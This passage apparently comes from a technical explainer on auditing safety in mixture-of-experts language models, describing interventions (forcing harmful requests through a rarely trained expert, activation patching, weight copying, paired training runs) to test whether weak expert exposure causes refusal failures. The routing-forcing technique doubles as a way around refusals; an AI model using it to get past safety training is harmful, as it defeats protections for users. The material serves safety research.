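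Coverage is also correlational, since it records which parts are active when a model answers but not which parts caused the answer. One criterion that Ren and colleagues tested is called causality-aware because it estimates which neurons influence others. It rose more for errors than for harmless changes in all three types of model, but only by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points. However, the estimates come from statistical tests on recorded activations, not from changing anything in the network.

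To establish a cause, researchers have to intervene. The experiments in earlier sections suggest several checks for a part with low exposure, such as expert 8:

| Question | Intervention |
|---|---|
| Does safety depend on avoiding this part? | Force harmful requests through it, as in the experiments that restored a model's original routing |
| Does its activity produce the harmful answer? | Set its output to the value it takes on a refused request (activation patching) and see whether the answer changes |
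| Do its weights carry refusal? | Copy them into a model without safety training |
| Did missing training data cause the failure? | Train two copies of the model, one with examples that use the part and one with equally many that do not |

Per-token KL divergence can show where training has changed the output within a response. The intersection over union (IoU) of regions found with different prompts can show whether a location stays the same across prompts, but neither measure establishes a cause.

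To rule out the effect of an unfamiliar route, the developer should force the same request through another rarely used expert, such as expert 7. If the model answers harmfully only when the request goes through expert 8, the problem probably lies in that expert.

The experiment with two copies is the most expensive of the four, but it tests the remedy as well as the cause. Both copies get the same amount of extra safety training, but only one gets examples that use expert 8. If only that copy improves on requests that use expert 8, the missing exposure mattered. If both improve equally, refusal generalises to expert 8 without such examples, and the gap in the audit was harmless.
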